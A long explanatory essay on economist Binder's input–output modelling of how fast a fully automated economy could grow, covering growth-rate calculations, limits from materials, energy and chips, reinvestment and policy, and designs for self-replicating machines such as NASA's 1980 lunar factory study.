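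Together the two industries have 1,125 machines at work and make 1,000 new ones a year. If nothing wears out, the stock grows at 1,000/1,125 = 0.89 a year, so it doubles in 0.78 years.

An economy twice the size would have 2,250 machines and make 2,000 a year, so it would grow at the same rate. The growth rate is therefore limited, and the limit can rise only if someone finds a way to make machines using fewer machines or less material.

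If a tenth of the machines wear out each year, about 113 of the 1,000 new ones are replacements, and growth falls from 0.89 to 0.79 a year. Running every machine for twice as many hours would let half as many do the same work, which would double growth without wear to 1.78 a year.

To grow at its maximum rate, this economy must also have 56% of its machines making materials. If it starts with fewer, the machine-makers will be short of materials until that share rises. The real American economy has far too few machine-makers and metalworks for maximum growth, and correcting that would take years.

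### The general problem

John von Neumann posed the general version of this problem in the 1930s. *Von Neumann's growth model* (De Martino, Marinari and Romualdi, 2012) describes his economy as a closed system that has to make everything it uses, through a list of production processes with fixed inputs and outputs. He asked which processes to run, and at what scale, so that the supply of every good could grow by the largest possible common factor. Doubling a process's inputs always doubles its outputs in this model, so growth doesn't get harder as the economy expands. The mathematics applies to any system that makes its own inputs, and the paper uses it to study the chemical reactions inside a bacterium.

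Binder's version has one process for each product. It starts from the fact that, with no consumption, every good has only three uses:

x = A·x + D·x + g·B·x

Here x is the list of yearly outputs, one for each industry. The table A gives the amount of each good that an industry uses up per unit of its output, and B gives the stock of each capital good that it needs. D gives the yearly replacements for capital that wears out. In words, everything the economy makes goes into other products, replaces old capital or adds new capital. Rearranging gives

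(I − A − D)^(−1)·B·x = (1/g)·x

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list unchanged. Multiplying x by the matrix on the left changes its size but not its proportions, which makes x an eigenvector of that matrix and 1/g its eigenvalue. For tables like these, a theorem by Oskar Perron and Georg Frobenius guarantees that only one set of proportions works with every output positive, and that it belongs to the largest eigenvalue. In the two-industry economy, this eigenvalue is 1.125, the number of machines in use for every new machine made in a year, and g is again 1/1.125 = 0.89.

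This g is the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady growth that a given set of methods allows. It matters even for an economy that starts with the wrong proportions, because under turnpike theorems any long plan for maximum growth spends most of its time close to the right ones.

Wassily Leontief developed input–output tables in the 1930s and showed that they can forecast physical needs. According to Binder, he used them in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. That forecast covered five years in an economy that people still ran, so it only modestly supports a forecast for an automated economy that doubles every year.

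### From two industries to 398

Binder takes A from the 2017 American tables, which divide the economy into 398 sectors. B and D come from government estimates of how much capital each industry owns and how fast that capital loses value, typically 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for buildings. He also counts the roads, water systems and public power plants industry relies on, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion.

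Plant hours make a big difference, as they did in the small example. Many factories run one or two shifts, so the same equipment could produce more. Binder compares four cases using a Census Bureau survey of manufacturers:

- plants run as they did in the survey
- plants use their full capacity during their existing shifts
- plants have staff around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, but still stop for maintenance and tool changes
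- plants run all 168 hours of the week and never stop

An automated economy would probably fall between the last two. Robots could change tools faster than people do, but cutting tools would still wear out and furnaces would still need repair.

Robots and computers replace the workers. For physical work, each industry buys robot bodies at $30,000 each. Because a robot works nights and weekends, Binder counts it as four full-time workers, who would each cost about $70,000 a year. The six-week payback time discussed earlier comes from these figures.

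Every automated job, including those done by robots, also needs computing. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre. Binder uses an estimate that a computer could match a human brain with 10^15 operations a second, which would let one server replace about 130 workers. On these figures, the server would earn back its cost in less than three weeks.

The table shows how the yearly growth rate changes as Binder adds each cost to the ones above it.

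| Costs included | Surveyed hours | Full capacity | Emergency | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant and materials only (free labour) | 0.61 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with all costs | 1.5 years | 1.3 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

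Running plants for more hours raises growth more than any one of the added costs lowers it. Binder assumes that machines wear out with age, regardless of how much they are used. If wear depended on use instead, the values in the first row would be about 0.025 lower in an emergency and 0.09 lower with plants running around the clock.

In an economy growing this fast, construction would rise from 4.7% of output to about 20%, and machinery from 1.1% to 17%. Robot manufacturing would make up only 1.4%, and data centres 0.5%.

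### What if robots cost ten times as much?

Because those shares are small, the price of robots has a fairly small effect. In the small example, 1/g was the number of machines in use for each new machine a year. In the full calculation, it is the amount of capital the economy needs, measured in years of net output. With free labour and emergency hours, this is 1/0.85, or 1.18 years. Paying for robots and computing raises it to 1.27 years, so they account for only about 7% of the total. The rest is buildings, machine tools, power plants and other capital.

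If robots and computing cost ten times as much, their share of the total would rise from 0.09 years to about 0.9 years, bringing the total to about 2.1 years. That implies growth of 0.48 a year, close to the 0.46 in Binder's full model. A tenfold price rise therefore cuts growth by a little over 40%, and the economy still doubles in a year and a half.

Binder calls this effect insignificant, which seems too strong, since it adds more than seven months to every doubling. But robots could perform much worse than Binder assumes without slowing growth by more than this. If a $30,000 robot could work only four hours a day, its labour would cost six times Binder's hourly figure, which is still below the tenfold case.

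Computing is the bigger uncertainty, because plausible estimates of how much computing is needed to match a brain span a factor of 10,000. If robots and computing both cost a hundred times as much, the same arithmetic gives growth of only about 10% a year, with a doubling time of seven years. Binder expects the computing needed for a given task to keep getting cheaper, so costs that high might not last long.

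### Waiting for factories

The first section's equation for delays also applies to a whole economy. Suppose each unit of capital in service makes k units of new capital a year, and each new unit enters service after a delay of L years.

The capital entering service today comes from the stock of L years ago, which was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(−g·L). With all output reinvested and no wear, the growth rate is therefore

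g = k·e^(−g·L)

In the two-industry economy, k is 0.89. If new machines take half a year to enter service, g falls to 0.64, because 0.89 × e^(−0.32) is about 0.64. The doubling time rises from nine months to thirteen. At any moment, 28% of the economy's machines are in transit or waiting for installation.

Because g appears on both sides, delays hurt fast economies most. The next table keeps the half-year delay and makes capital more productive.

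| New capital per unit each year (k) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a half-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.89 | 9.4 months | 13 months |
| 1.78 | 4.7 months | 7.9 months |
| 8.9 | 4 weeks | 3.3 months |

Making capital ten times as productive only cuts the doubling time to about a quarter. When the delay in building new machines is long compared with the doubling time, growth depends on the productivity of capital, k, only through its logarithm, so making machines more productive speeds growth much less than building them faster.

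Binder's headline figures assume an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. Because builders install materials throughout a project, the average delay is about half the construction time, so six months corresponds to a factory that takes a year to build. A year seems reasonable, and perhaps cautious, given that Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days and robot crews could work around the clock.

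The growth rate is not very sensitive to these figures. With emergency hours, and before any extra mining costs, it is about 0.66 a year if the average delay is six months for buildings and about five weeks for equipment. It rises to 0.70 if the delay for buildings is three months, and falls to 0.48 if that delay is two years, as in projects that take four years to build.

Binder later replaced the two averages with a separate delay for each industry, and the overall growth rate changed little. In these figures, an airliner takes 9 to 12 months to assemble and an advanced chip spends 90 days in production. A large power transformer takes about three months to make, although customers now wait years for one. Binder counts only the three months because the rest of the wait is time in a queue. This is reasonable if transformer factories have already grown as fast as the rest of the economy,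 but it would be far too optimistic for the first few years of a boom.

### Copper, oil and electricity

A real economy has to mine raw materials as well as use machines to make more machines. Miners take the best deposits first, so each tonne of metal needs more equipment as the economy grows. Copper is the most important example. Ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today, and each time that share halves, miners have to dig up and crush twice as much rock to get the same amount of copper.

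The table shows what Binder expects if the world's capital stock grows with present methods. For comparison, about 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain.

| Size of the capital stock | Copper in the poorest ore mined | Mining equipment per tonne of copper | Oil needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times today's | 0.37% | 1.4 times today's | 700–1,000 billion barrels |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2 times | 2,500–3,500 billion barrels |
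| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3 times | More than any estimate of supply |

Even if mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall only from 0.788 to 0.780 a year, because mining these metals is a small part of the economy.

Copper could still limit the economy's final size. If the economy doubled every 1.2 years, it would be ten times its present size in four years. It would then need about 7 billion tonnes of copper beyond the roughly 800 million already mined, nearly all of which is still in use. Estimates of all remaining copper, including undiscovered deposits, are 5 to 6 billion tonnes. Below a grade of about 0.1%, the copper is locked inside ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy.

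Replacing copper with aluminium would probably remove this limit. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium, and aluminium motors are only about 1.3 times as large as copper ones. The extra size is acceptable in a pump but awkward in a robot's finger. Motors that run hot also need magnets containing dysprosium, a rare earth metal. To get enough of it, miners might have to process 50 to 100 times its weight in other rare earths that nobody needed. Iron, which matters most for machines and buildings, is plentiful.

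Oil is more of a problem. By Binder's rough estimate, making the buildings and machines that exist today took about 500 billion barrels, a third of all the oil ever extracted. The remaining oil could supply one doubling but not a fivefold expansion, which the economy would reach in less than three years at the headline speed. Natural gas would last until the economy was eight to ten times its present size, and coal much longer, though burning coal on that scale would be disastrous for the climate. The oil limit applies to present methods of production, and an economy could get past it by using electricity or other fuels, including liquid fuel made from coal and gas.

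Switching to electricity would slow growth, because solar panels and nuclear plants need more capital up front than plants that burn fuel. The rates in the next table are for emergency hours and do not include construction delays.

| Energy supply | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's cost | 0.79 | 10.5 months |
| Oil and gas need five times the capital | 0.58 | 1.2 years |
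| Nuclear power, 2030 costs | 0.50 | 1.4 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Solar with four hours of batteries, 2023 costs | 0.37 | 1.9 years |

Batteries cause most of the slowdown. Without them, solar power would allow growth of 0.68 a year at 2030 costs, but factories would have to stop every evening. Four hours of storage would not keep factories running through a winter night, so growth on a reliable solar grid would probably be slower still.

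These results also raise doubts about the headline figure of 0.59 a year, a doubling time of about 1.2 years. Binder allows for both poorer ores and the move away from fossil fuels by doubling the capital that mining needs, which lowers growth from 0.79 to 0.70. But in the separate calculation for solar power with batteries, the energy switch alone lowers it to 0.45. Adding the usual construction delays would reduce that to roughly 0.4, a doubling time of about 1.7 years. Binder acknowledges elsewhere that an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double. The 1.2-year figure therefore better fits an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.

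### Better methods for an economy with cheap labour

Other assumptions make the estimate too low. American firms chose their 2017 production methods when workers were expensive and borrowing was cheap. In an automated economy, robots and computing would do a worker's job for about 8% of the present wage, while capital would be valuable because it could double within a year. Binder estimated how much faster the economy could grow if firms chose their methods again under those conditions, using only present or past technology.

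Firms without workers could drop the offices, payroll systems and driver's cabs mentioned earlier. Removing these raises growth to 0.88 a year, a figure that accounts for delays, which AI has shortened by managing projects better. Binder is most confident about this change, and it seems hard to dispute.

Firms could also build things that wear out sooner. Suppose a durable machine costs $100,000 and lasts 30 years, while a flimsier one costs $60,000 and lasts 10. At an interest rate of 5%, the durable machine costs about $6,400 a year and the flimsy one $7,600. If the economy doubled every year, implying a 69% return on capital with continuous compounding, the durable machine would cost $69,000 a year and the flimsy one only $41,000. The economy would be a billion times larger by the time the durable machine wore out, so the machine's later years of service would be worth almost nothing today.

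Firms could also use more labour and less equipment. In the two-industry economy, suppose an older way of making materials, too expensive at human wages, needs half as many machines but many more workers. Robots equivalent to a tenth of a machine per unit of materials can replace those workers. The materials industry then needs the equivalent of 0.6 machines per unit instead of one, and growth rises from 0.89 to 1.14 a year.

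For decades, American manufacturers have replaced workers with more and better equipment. A steel mill that employed fifty people in 1947 might now employ five, with far more machinery. This change raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed to make each product. As a result, the von Neumann growth rate with free labour has more than halved since 1947.

Binder uses a computer to choose the best method for each product from the tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 sectors are similar enough across the years to compare. Accounting, for example, has changed too much since 1947. Each year's methods also come as a package, so choosing the 1972 method for smelting aluminium means using construction and legal services from 1972 too. The chosen methods come from the oldest tables for much of heavy industry and from the 1987 table for most machinery.

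The results below are for emergency hours. They include delays, and none of them counts offices or other facilities for people.

| Methods available | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 2017 methods with better management, shorter-lived capital and more robot labour | 1.28–1.41 | 6–6.5 months |
| Older methods for goods measured in tonnes or other physical units | 1.12 | 7.5 months |
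| Older methods for all 97 sectors, with better management and shorter-lived capital | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

Binder's central estimate is a growth rate between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling time of four to eight months. The lower half of the range of growth rates has better support. The estimates for shorter-lived capital depend on how far engineers could cut the cost of each kind of asset, and those numbers are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements. The estimates for robot labour extrapolate from studies of how firms respond to small changes in wages to a fall of more than 90%. Firms might run out of ways to use extra workers long before wages fell that far.

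Energy is also a concern, because Binder did not recalculate the effects of depletion for the new methods. With 2017 methods and no facilities for people, switching the whole economy to solar power lowers the maximum growth rate, before accounting for delays, from 1.15 a year to 0.48. Growth at the central estimate of 1 to 2 a year therefore seems to require either fossil fuels or clean energy cheaper than today's. Technology that does not exist yet could supply that energy and speed up much else.

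### How reliable are the tables?

The tables record dollars, although growth depends on physical quantities. Prices distort the calculated growth rate only when buyers pay different amounts for the same thing or when a sector includes very different products. Suppose a unit of materials in the small example costs twice as much as a machine. A dollar's worth of machines then requires a dollar's worth of materials instead of 0.5 units, and a dollar's worth of materials requires half a dollar's worth of machines instead of one machine. The two changes cancel out, so growth is still 0.89 a year.

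The way old capital is valued may be a more serious problem. Government figures treat a building that has lost half its value as half a building, but it may still shelter as many machines as when it was new. An economy that doubled every year would consist almost entirely of new buildings and machines, and would have to pay full price for them. If industry needed 50% more capital than the figures show, growth in the two-industry example would fall by a third, to 0.59 a year. The figures also err in the other direction. Much of the recorded loss in value comes from assets becoming obsolete, which would not happen if technology stood still, so the economy would need fewer replacements.

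Even 398 sectors are coarse, and the data on how much capital industries own cover only about 70 groups. Binder tests the effect of coarser data with international tables that have 45 sectors. With free labour and ordinary hours, these give a US growth rate of 0.54 a year instead of 0.61, which suggests that coarse data make growth look slightly slower. The same tables give 0.39 for Germany, 0.50 for Japan and 0.68 for France, so the result is not unique to American statistics. Binder found no reliable data for China, the largest maker of humanoid robots.

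Dividing the economy into broad sectors can also hide a shortage of one specialized product, such as the machines that grind gears for robots. This is not a problem in steady growth, because the makers of those machines expand along with the rest of the economy. It could be a serious problem before the economy reaches steady growth, as could a shortage of chips.

No table describes a robot industry, so Binder assumed that it buys a mix of what makers of machinery, electronics, cars and electrical equipment buy, and that its factories resemble car plants. These assumptions could easily be wrong by a factor of two, but robots are only 1.4% of output, so an error that size would hardly matter.

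Binder also ignores learning from experience, which would speed up growth over time, so the estimate is cautious in that respect.

### Assuming that the AI exists

Errors in the data could plausibly lengthen the doubling time from one year to two or three, but they are unlikely to bring growth down to the few per cent a year that most economists expect. Growth would be that slow only if people remained necessary for some of the work or decided to reinvest very little.

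Binder assumes full automation from the start but does not think current AI is close to it. The calculation therefore does not contradict Jones and Tonetti, who expect slow acceleration because people will keep doing some essential tasks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* treats the dispute over growth as a disagreement about technology. Economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and they may be right. In Trammell and Korinek's theoretical models, too, fully automating production is enough to raise growth dramatically, even if people still do all the research.

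Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder on an online forum, commented that the work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely one is. That is a fair criticism. Someone who thinks full automation has a 10% chance of arriving by 2040 should give at most a 10% chance to the economy doubling every year by then, however good the input–output data are.

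## How long the change from today's economy would take

An economy able to double every year would not do so in its first year, because it would have to start with today's factories. Most of the American economy makes goods and services for people to consume, and too little of it makes the machines, metal and power plants needed to grow that fast. Binder estimates that electricity output would take about four years to double after full automation, and about two more to double again.

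These figures assume that robots and AI can already do every job. They also depend on how much output people reinvest, whether governments allow the construction, and whether chipmakers can keep up with demand.

### An economy built for consumers

Six industries supply most new capital. They produce about 10% of American output now and would produce about 62% in an economy growing at its maximum rate. The shares below, from *The AI Industrial Explosion*, are only a rough guide, because prices would shift as the economy changed.

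| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Basic metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Metal products | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |

A small example shows why the first doubling is the slowest. Suppose 5% of an economy's machines make other machines, at a rate of one a year each, and the other 95% make consumer goods. Nothing wears out, and every new machine also makes machines. The number of machine-making machines doubles every eight months, but there are so few of them at first that the economy's total stock of machines takes three years to double. It doubles again in 13 months, and a third time in 10.

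Investors who built an automated industry from nothing would face the same slow start. Suppose they put a fraction i of national output into it each year, it grows at a rate g by reinvesting its own output, and each unit of yearly output requires κ units of capital. If the rest of the economy stays the same size, total output doubles after

T = (1/g)·ln(1 + κg/i)

The fraction i appears only inside the logarithm, so changing it has a fairly small effect. Binder estimates that output would double in about five years if investors put in 13% of it, roughly the share the United States now spends on buildings and equipment. If they put in only 0.1%, output would still double in about twelve years.

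### A model with 71 industries

Binder's fuller model uses 71 industries instead of the 398 in the earlier calculation, because the larger problem takes too long to solve. Using fewer industries lowers the maximum growth rate slightly, from 0.79 to 0.71 a year when plants run emergency hours.

At each moment, an imaginary planner decides how much of each industry's capacity to use and how much new capacity to build. No industry can produce more than its capital allows. New capital must come from the output left after industries have used up their inputs, replaced worn-out equipment and supplied consumers. Consumption and net exports stay at their present level, so living standards stay the same and all additional output goes into growth. The planner tries to get as far as possible along the path of maximum growth, but almost any other long-term aim would lead to the same early investments.

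In this model, machinery and metals double within months because they start small. Construction takes longer, and utilities take longest because they are already a large part of the economy and need a lot of capital to expand. Binder treats the output of utilities, which is mostly energy, as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything else requires energy.

| Energy output | Present plant hours | Emergency hours |
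|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Second doubling | 1.9 years | 1.4 years |
| Third doubling | 1.5 years | 1.1 years |
| Each doubling at maximum growth | 1.3 years | 1.0 year |

By the third doubling, the economy has nearly the right mix of industries and grows almost as fast as present methods allow. The price of robots again matters little. If labour were free, the first doubling at present plant hours would take 4.1 years instead of 4.3.

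At emergency hours, the number of robots rises from almost none to more than 20 million by about year 4 and hundreds of millions by year 8. This fits with Denain and Rivière's plausible range for human-run factories of 5 to 10 million robots a year after three years of high demand. One more year at the same growth rate would bring the total built to roughly 13 to 28 million.

Tearing down or converting existing buildings would save a few months at most. American fixed assets are worth about $50 trillion, but people still use most of them, and houses are little help in building a steelworks. Converting car plants, as Todd proposes, could greatly speed up robot production, but in this model a shortage of energy slows the economy more than a shortage of robots does.

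The table assumes new capital starts work immediately. Binder thinks an average delay of 0.3 to 0.5 years is realistic for an automated economy, which lengthens the first doubling at emergency hours from 2.4 years to about 4. The increase is several times the delay because the delays follow one another. For example, a new power plant needs turbines from a new factory, which needed machine tools and steel from other new plants.

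Early delays could be longer, since builders would still be learning to use robots and investors might hesitate. Waits for power transformers are already years long and would grow at the start of a boom. But the economy may be making many more machines and power plants than today by the time full automation arrives, which would shorten the change. Binder does not estimate either effect.

Firms also take time to adopt new technology. Binder expects AI workers to spread faster than cars or trains did, because hiring them would be more like hiring skilled people. He calls a few years' delay a rounding error next to the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. A delay that short matters little for predicting the date of a boom, but it would nearly double the length of the change.

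### How much people reinvest

People would control a fully automated economy mainly by choosing how much of its output to reinvest. In Binder's model, if consumption stays at today's level, investment passes 60% of output by year 2 and approaches 90% by year 4. Private investment in the United States is now less than a fifth of output. Voters seem unlikely to accept four years with no rise in living standards while industry booms, especially since Binder expects the prices of physical goods to rise at first, as investors outbid everyone else for machinery and builders.

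A limit on reinvestment would slow the change less than one might expect. The next table combines such limits with construction delays, at emergency hours. Each entry gives the years until energy output first doubles, then the additional years until it doubles again.

| Largest share of output invested | No delay | Half-year average delay | One-year average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 2.4, then 1.4 | 4.1, then 1.9 | 5.6, then 2.2 |
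| 50% | 2.6, then 1.9 | 4.3, then 2.3 | 5.8, then 2.6 |
| 30% | 3.8, then 2.8 | 5.3, then 3.2 | 6.7, then more than 3.3 |

Binder considers four to five years the most plausible range for the first doubling. Investing more than about 70% of output brings no further gain because the industries that make capital goods cannot expand any faster. Investing only 20% still doubles energy output in just under six years if there are no delays.

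Reinvesting more would also eventually raise consumption. In the model, consumption at investment shares of 60–80% overtakes consumption at lower shares within a few years and is far higher by year 8.

#### What a far-sighted planner would choose

Economists have a standard way to work out how much to reinvest. If capital can grow at a maximum rate g*, putting off a little consumption for a year yields g* more of it. But people value the future less than the present, at a discount rate ρ, because they are impatient or fear that they will not live to enjoy it. They also get less from extra consumption as they become richer. If consumption grows at a rate g, the value of a little more of it falls by η·g a year, where η measures how quickly people tire of having more. A planner would keep reinvesting until the gain from waiting equalled the loss, so that g* = ρ + η·g. Growth is then

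g = (g* − ρ)/η

Binder calculates a maximum growth rate of 0.59 a year with delays and costlier mining. If ρ is 0.10 and η is 1.5, growth is (0.59 − 0.10)/1.5, or about 0.33 a year. The economy then reinvests a little over half of its net output and doubles in 2.1 years, instead of 1.2 years at the maximum rate.

| Discount rate (ρ) | η | Growth per year | Share reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
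| 0.02 | 1 | 0.57 | 97% | 1.2 years |
| 0.10 | 1.5 | 0.33 | 55% | 2.1 years |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.25 | 42% | 2.8 years |
| 0.30 | 1.5 | 0.19 | 33% | 3.6 years |

Most estimates of η lie between 1 and 2, and the average answer in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35. A discount rate of 0.30 would be extraordinarily high in normal times, but it might make sense to people who expected a large chance of war or another disaster each year. If they thought the danger great enough to put ρ above 0.59, they would not invest in growth at all.

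The estimates of η come from a world in which consumption grows by a few per cent a year, so they may be of little use for one in which it doubles every two years. The formula also assumes that one planner decides for everybody. Binder sees no good reason to trust any particular model of saving in such a strange economy, so the fixed shares in the earlier table are probably more useful.

### Would anyone want so much?

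Limited consumer demand, the objection raised earlier, would matter little at first because factories would sell mostly to other factories. But owners build a steelworks because they expect people to want the products eventually made with its steel. If they expected demand to run out in year 10, they would stop expanding a year or two earlier, because any factories built after that would not have time to pay for themselves.

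Ordinary consumption could absorb roughly a decade of growth. Binder thinks an automated economy could give everyone the living standard of a wealthy American within about ten years, which requires the tenfold rise in output mentioned earlier. But that estimate counts everything people want, including things many of them could not pay for. If robots pushed down wages and most income went to the owners of machines, demand would run out sooner unless those owners or governments paid for the houses and other goods that poor people wanted.

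Governments can also order things that no consumer would. Replacing the world's coal and gas plants would take an enormous amount of capital, and some rulers might want to rebuild whole countries to suit an ideology or a religion. The reader who raised the objection was not persuaded, replying that an economy could in principle keep doubling to cover the solar system with statues of a great leader, but that people who predict rapid growth do not usually have that in mind.

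Military rivalry is a more serious answer. Forethought expects that a country leading in AI and robotics could quickly gain a decisive military advantage if industry grew fast enough. In Binder's example, two countries start at the same size and could each grow at 0.8 a year. If one reinvests everything and the other half, the first produces about twice as much as the other after two years.

Whether rivalry speeds up growth depends on when the countries expect to fight, because weapons do not add to a country's capacity to produce. Suppose the second country spends the other half of its output on weapons. After two years it has an arsenal worth about a year and a half of its original output, and its rival has none. If both then switched entirely to weapons, the first country would need about seven months to catch up. It gains from reinvesting everything only if its rival does not attack before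 it catches up. A country that feared war next month would make weapons now and grow more slowly.

### Could chips hold everything back?

AI runs on chips, and the most advanced ones are among the hardest products to make in larger numbers. Some readers of Binder's work suspect that chips would limit the speed of an industrial explosion more than steel or electricity would.

The strongest case for slow expansion is *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip plant in the United States. The engineer imagines AI that does all computer-based office work at ten times human speed, then adds capable humanoid robots. Even with both, the engineer estimates that capacity for advanced chips would grow by only about 17–18% a year over the next two or three years, up from the 14% the industry already expects.

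Robots would help little in expanding chip production, because advanced chip plants are already highly automated and companies can train maintenance technicians quickly. Most of the delays have other causes. A plant takes two to four years to build. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and each takes four to five months to assemble. A silicon wafer then takes months to go through thousands of steps. These steps can interact in ways that nobody fully understands, so a small change at step 50 may cause defects at step 350. Engineers therefore have to make real wafers, find the faults and try again. Getting a new process to work well has usually taken one or two years. AI could analyse each batch faster, but engineers would still have to wait for the next batch.

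The engineer calls the 17–18% figure a guess, and would reconsider if AI helped ASML roughly triple its output within two years. ASML is already expanding faster than that guess might suggest, with human workers. It had planned to raise capacity by 30% in 2027 and possibly by another 30% in 2028 (Gore-Langton, *ASML posts record quarter as AI demand outpaces expansion plans*, 2026). At that rate, capacity would double in 2.6 years. According to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026), even this will not fully meet demand, and ASML is looking for ways to expand further. Chip output would rise more slowly at first, because each year's new machines add to a much larger number already in use.

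Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, doubts that chips would be the bottleneck. He argues that they are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, even at pessimistic prices, and that companies can allow for long production times by building more chip plants. He admits that he has not studied the question in detail and that the 71-industry model could hide a chip shortage inside a broader industry. This gap is serious because the model in effect lets a dollar's worth of ordinary electronics capacity produce a dollar's worth of advanced chips.

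The effect of a chip shortage would depend mainly on how much computing each robot needs. In Binder's earlier calculation, one server with eight chips replaces about 130 workers. At that rate, 100 million robots working around the clock would need about 25 million AI chips, which chipmakers could plausibly supply within several years. If AI needed 1,000 times as much computing, the same robots would need 25 billion chips. Binder agrees that this would slow growth considerably, at least for a while.

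Falling computing needs could make up for slow chip production. If chip capacity grew by 18% a year while the number of robots doubled annually, the computing used by each robot would have to fall by 41% a year. Companies could also move chips to robots from less valuable uses, and some robots might manage with older chips that do not require ASML's most advanced machines. A chip shortage therefore seems more likely to delay the start of a boom, or to leave robots with less capable AI, than to hold the economy to 18% growth for a decade. The Samsung engineer's forecast covers only the next two or three years, when the economy also grows slowly in Binder's model.

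### Permits, bans and competition

Governments could slow the change without meaning to. In Binder's model, the time to the first doubling rises roughly in proportion to the construction delay, and lengthening the average delay from six months to one year adds about a year and a half. If permits and lawsuits pushed the average to two years, the first doubling would take eight or nine years. Erdil and Besiroglu list the strength of regulation among the main open questions about explosive growth.

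Binder thinks deliberate restraint would probably fail. If the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have a vastly larger industrial base. If both gave it up, they would still have to stop every other country from developing or importing robots and the AI to run them. Countries would always have an incentive to break the agreement, and Binder expects one eventually would.

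This assumes that an automated economy could start almost anywhere, but a country that broke an agreement would need machine tools, chips and minerals, and might have to buy many of them from countries that kept it. ASML's position gives the Dutch government and its allies some control over who can make advanced chips. Restraint becomes easier the more the Samsung engineer is right about chips. But physical growth involves many more countries than AI software does. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* suggests that China and the Gulf states may play a large part in it, because they have strong industry and more permissive rules.

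Binder's argument also depends on the country that breaks the agreement being able to grow before others can respond. A country with 1% of world output would need nearly seven doublings to match the rest of the world. At two years each, these would take about 13 years, and the first would probably take longer than two. Other governments would have time to notice the new power plants and steelworks and to cut off trade. China or the United States would need far fewer doublings, so an agreement that included both would be much more stable than one that left either out.

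Owners' threats to move factories to a more permissive country work only if they can take their money and machines with them and trust the new government not to seize what they build. Governments can restrict exports of capital and machinery, though Britain's attempt to keep its industrial technology at home eventually failed.

Finally, the argument assumes that whoever controls reinvestment cares a lot about being richer or stronger than others. Voters might prefer shorter waits for houses and hospitals to a larger industrial base in ten years. But Binder warns that full automation could weaken voters' influence because governments would no longer need them as taxpayers and soldiers, much as rulers with oil wealth can ignore their citizens. People would still direct the economy, but perhaps very few of them would choose between consumption and growth.

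## Machines designed to copy themselves

In the cases so far, factories expand as a network. Steelworks supply machine makers, machine makers supply gear plants, and no single factory copies itself. Some engineers have proposed a compact system that would make nearly all its own parts and assemble them into a copy of itself. Once it worked, it would need very few people and could grow in places with no industry. But its designers would have to combine at one site many abilities that are now spread across thousands of companies.

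### Von Neumann's self-reproducing automaton

In the late 1940s, John von Neumann asked whether a machine could make another machine as complicated as itself. Living things do this all the time, although everyday experience suggests that machines can't, since a car factory is far more complicated than a car.

Von Neumann's machine has a stored description and three working units:

- a constructor, which can build any machine from a description of it
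- a copier, which duplicates a description without acting on it
- a controller, which runs the other two in the right order

Suppose the stored description is of the constructor, copier and controller themselves. The controller first has the copier duplicate the description. It then has the constructor use the original to build a new set of all three units. Finally, it attaches the duplicate to the new machine, which can then repeat the process.

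If the machine only followed the description, its offspring would have no description and could not make a third machine. Including the description in itself would not help, because it would then need a description of the description, and so on forever. Copying the description solves the problem because the copier does not have to interpret it. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) calls using the description both to build and to copy the key to avoiding the paradox. Cells use DNA in the same two ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it before they divide.

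Von Neumann's self-copying machine floats among an unlimited supply of finished parts. He admitted that this assumption left out half of the problem, and perhaps the more important half. He showed that self-copying is logically possible, but a real machine also needs a source of motors and bearings.

### NASA's lunar factory

In 1979, a NASA working group compared two ways of making a million tons of solar cells on the Moon, each starting with 100 tons of equipment. According to Freitas and Merkle, the group estimated that an ordinary factory would take 6,000 years, while a factory that first built copies of itself would take less than 20. NASA followed this up with a ten-week study in the summer of 1980, published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982).

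In the study's main design, a 100-ton "seed" lands on the Moon and spends a working year unpacking itself. Paving robots use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs, which form a floor 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up soil around the edge, and a chemical plant separates it into useful elements. A fabrication section casts and cuts parts, which other robots assemble into machines. Solar cells on a canopy above the floor supply the power.

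| Part of the seed | Estimated mass (tons) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15–76 |
| Solar canopy | 22 |
| Fabrication | 0.1–20 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly, storage, transport and repair | 6–7 |
| Mining robots | 4 |
| Computer and navigation beacons | 3 |
| Total | 63–146 |

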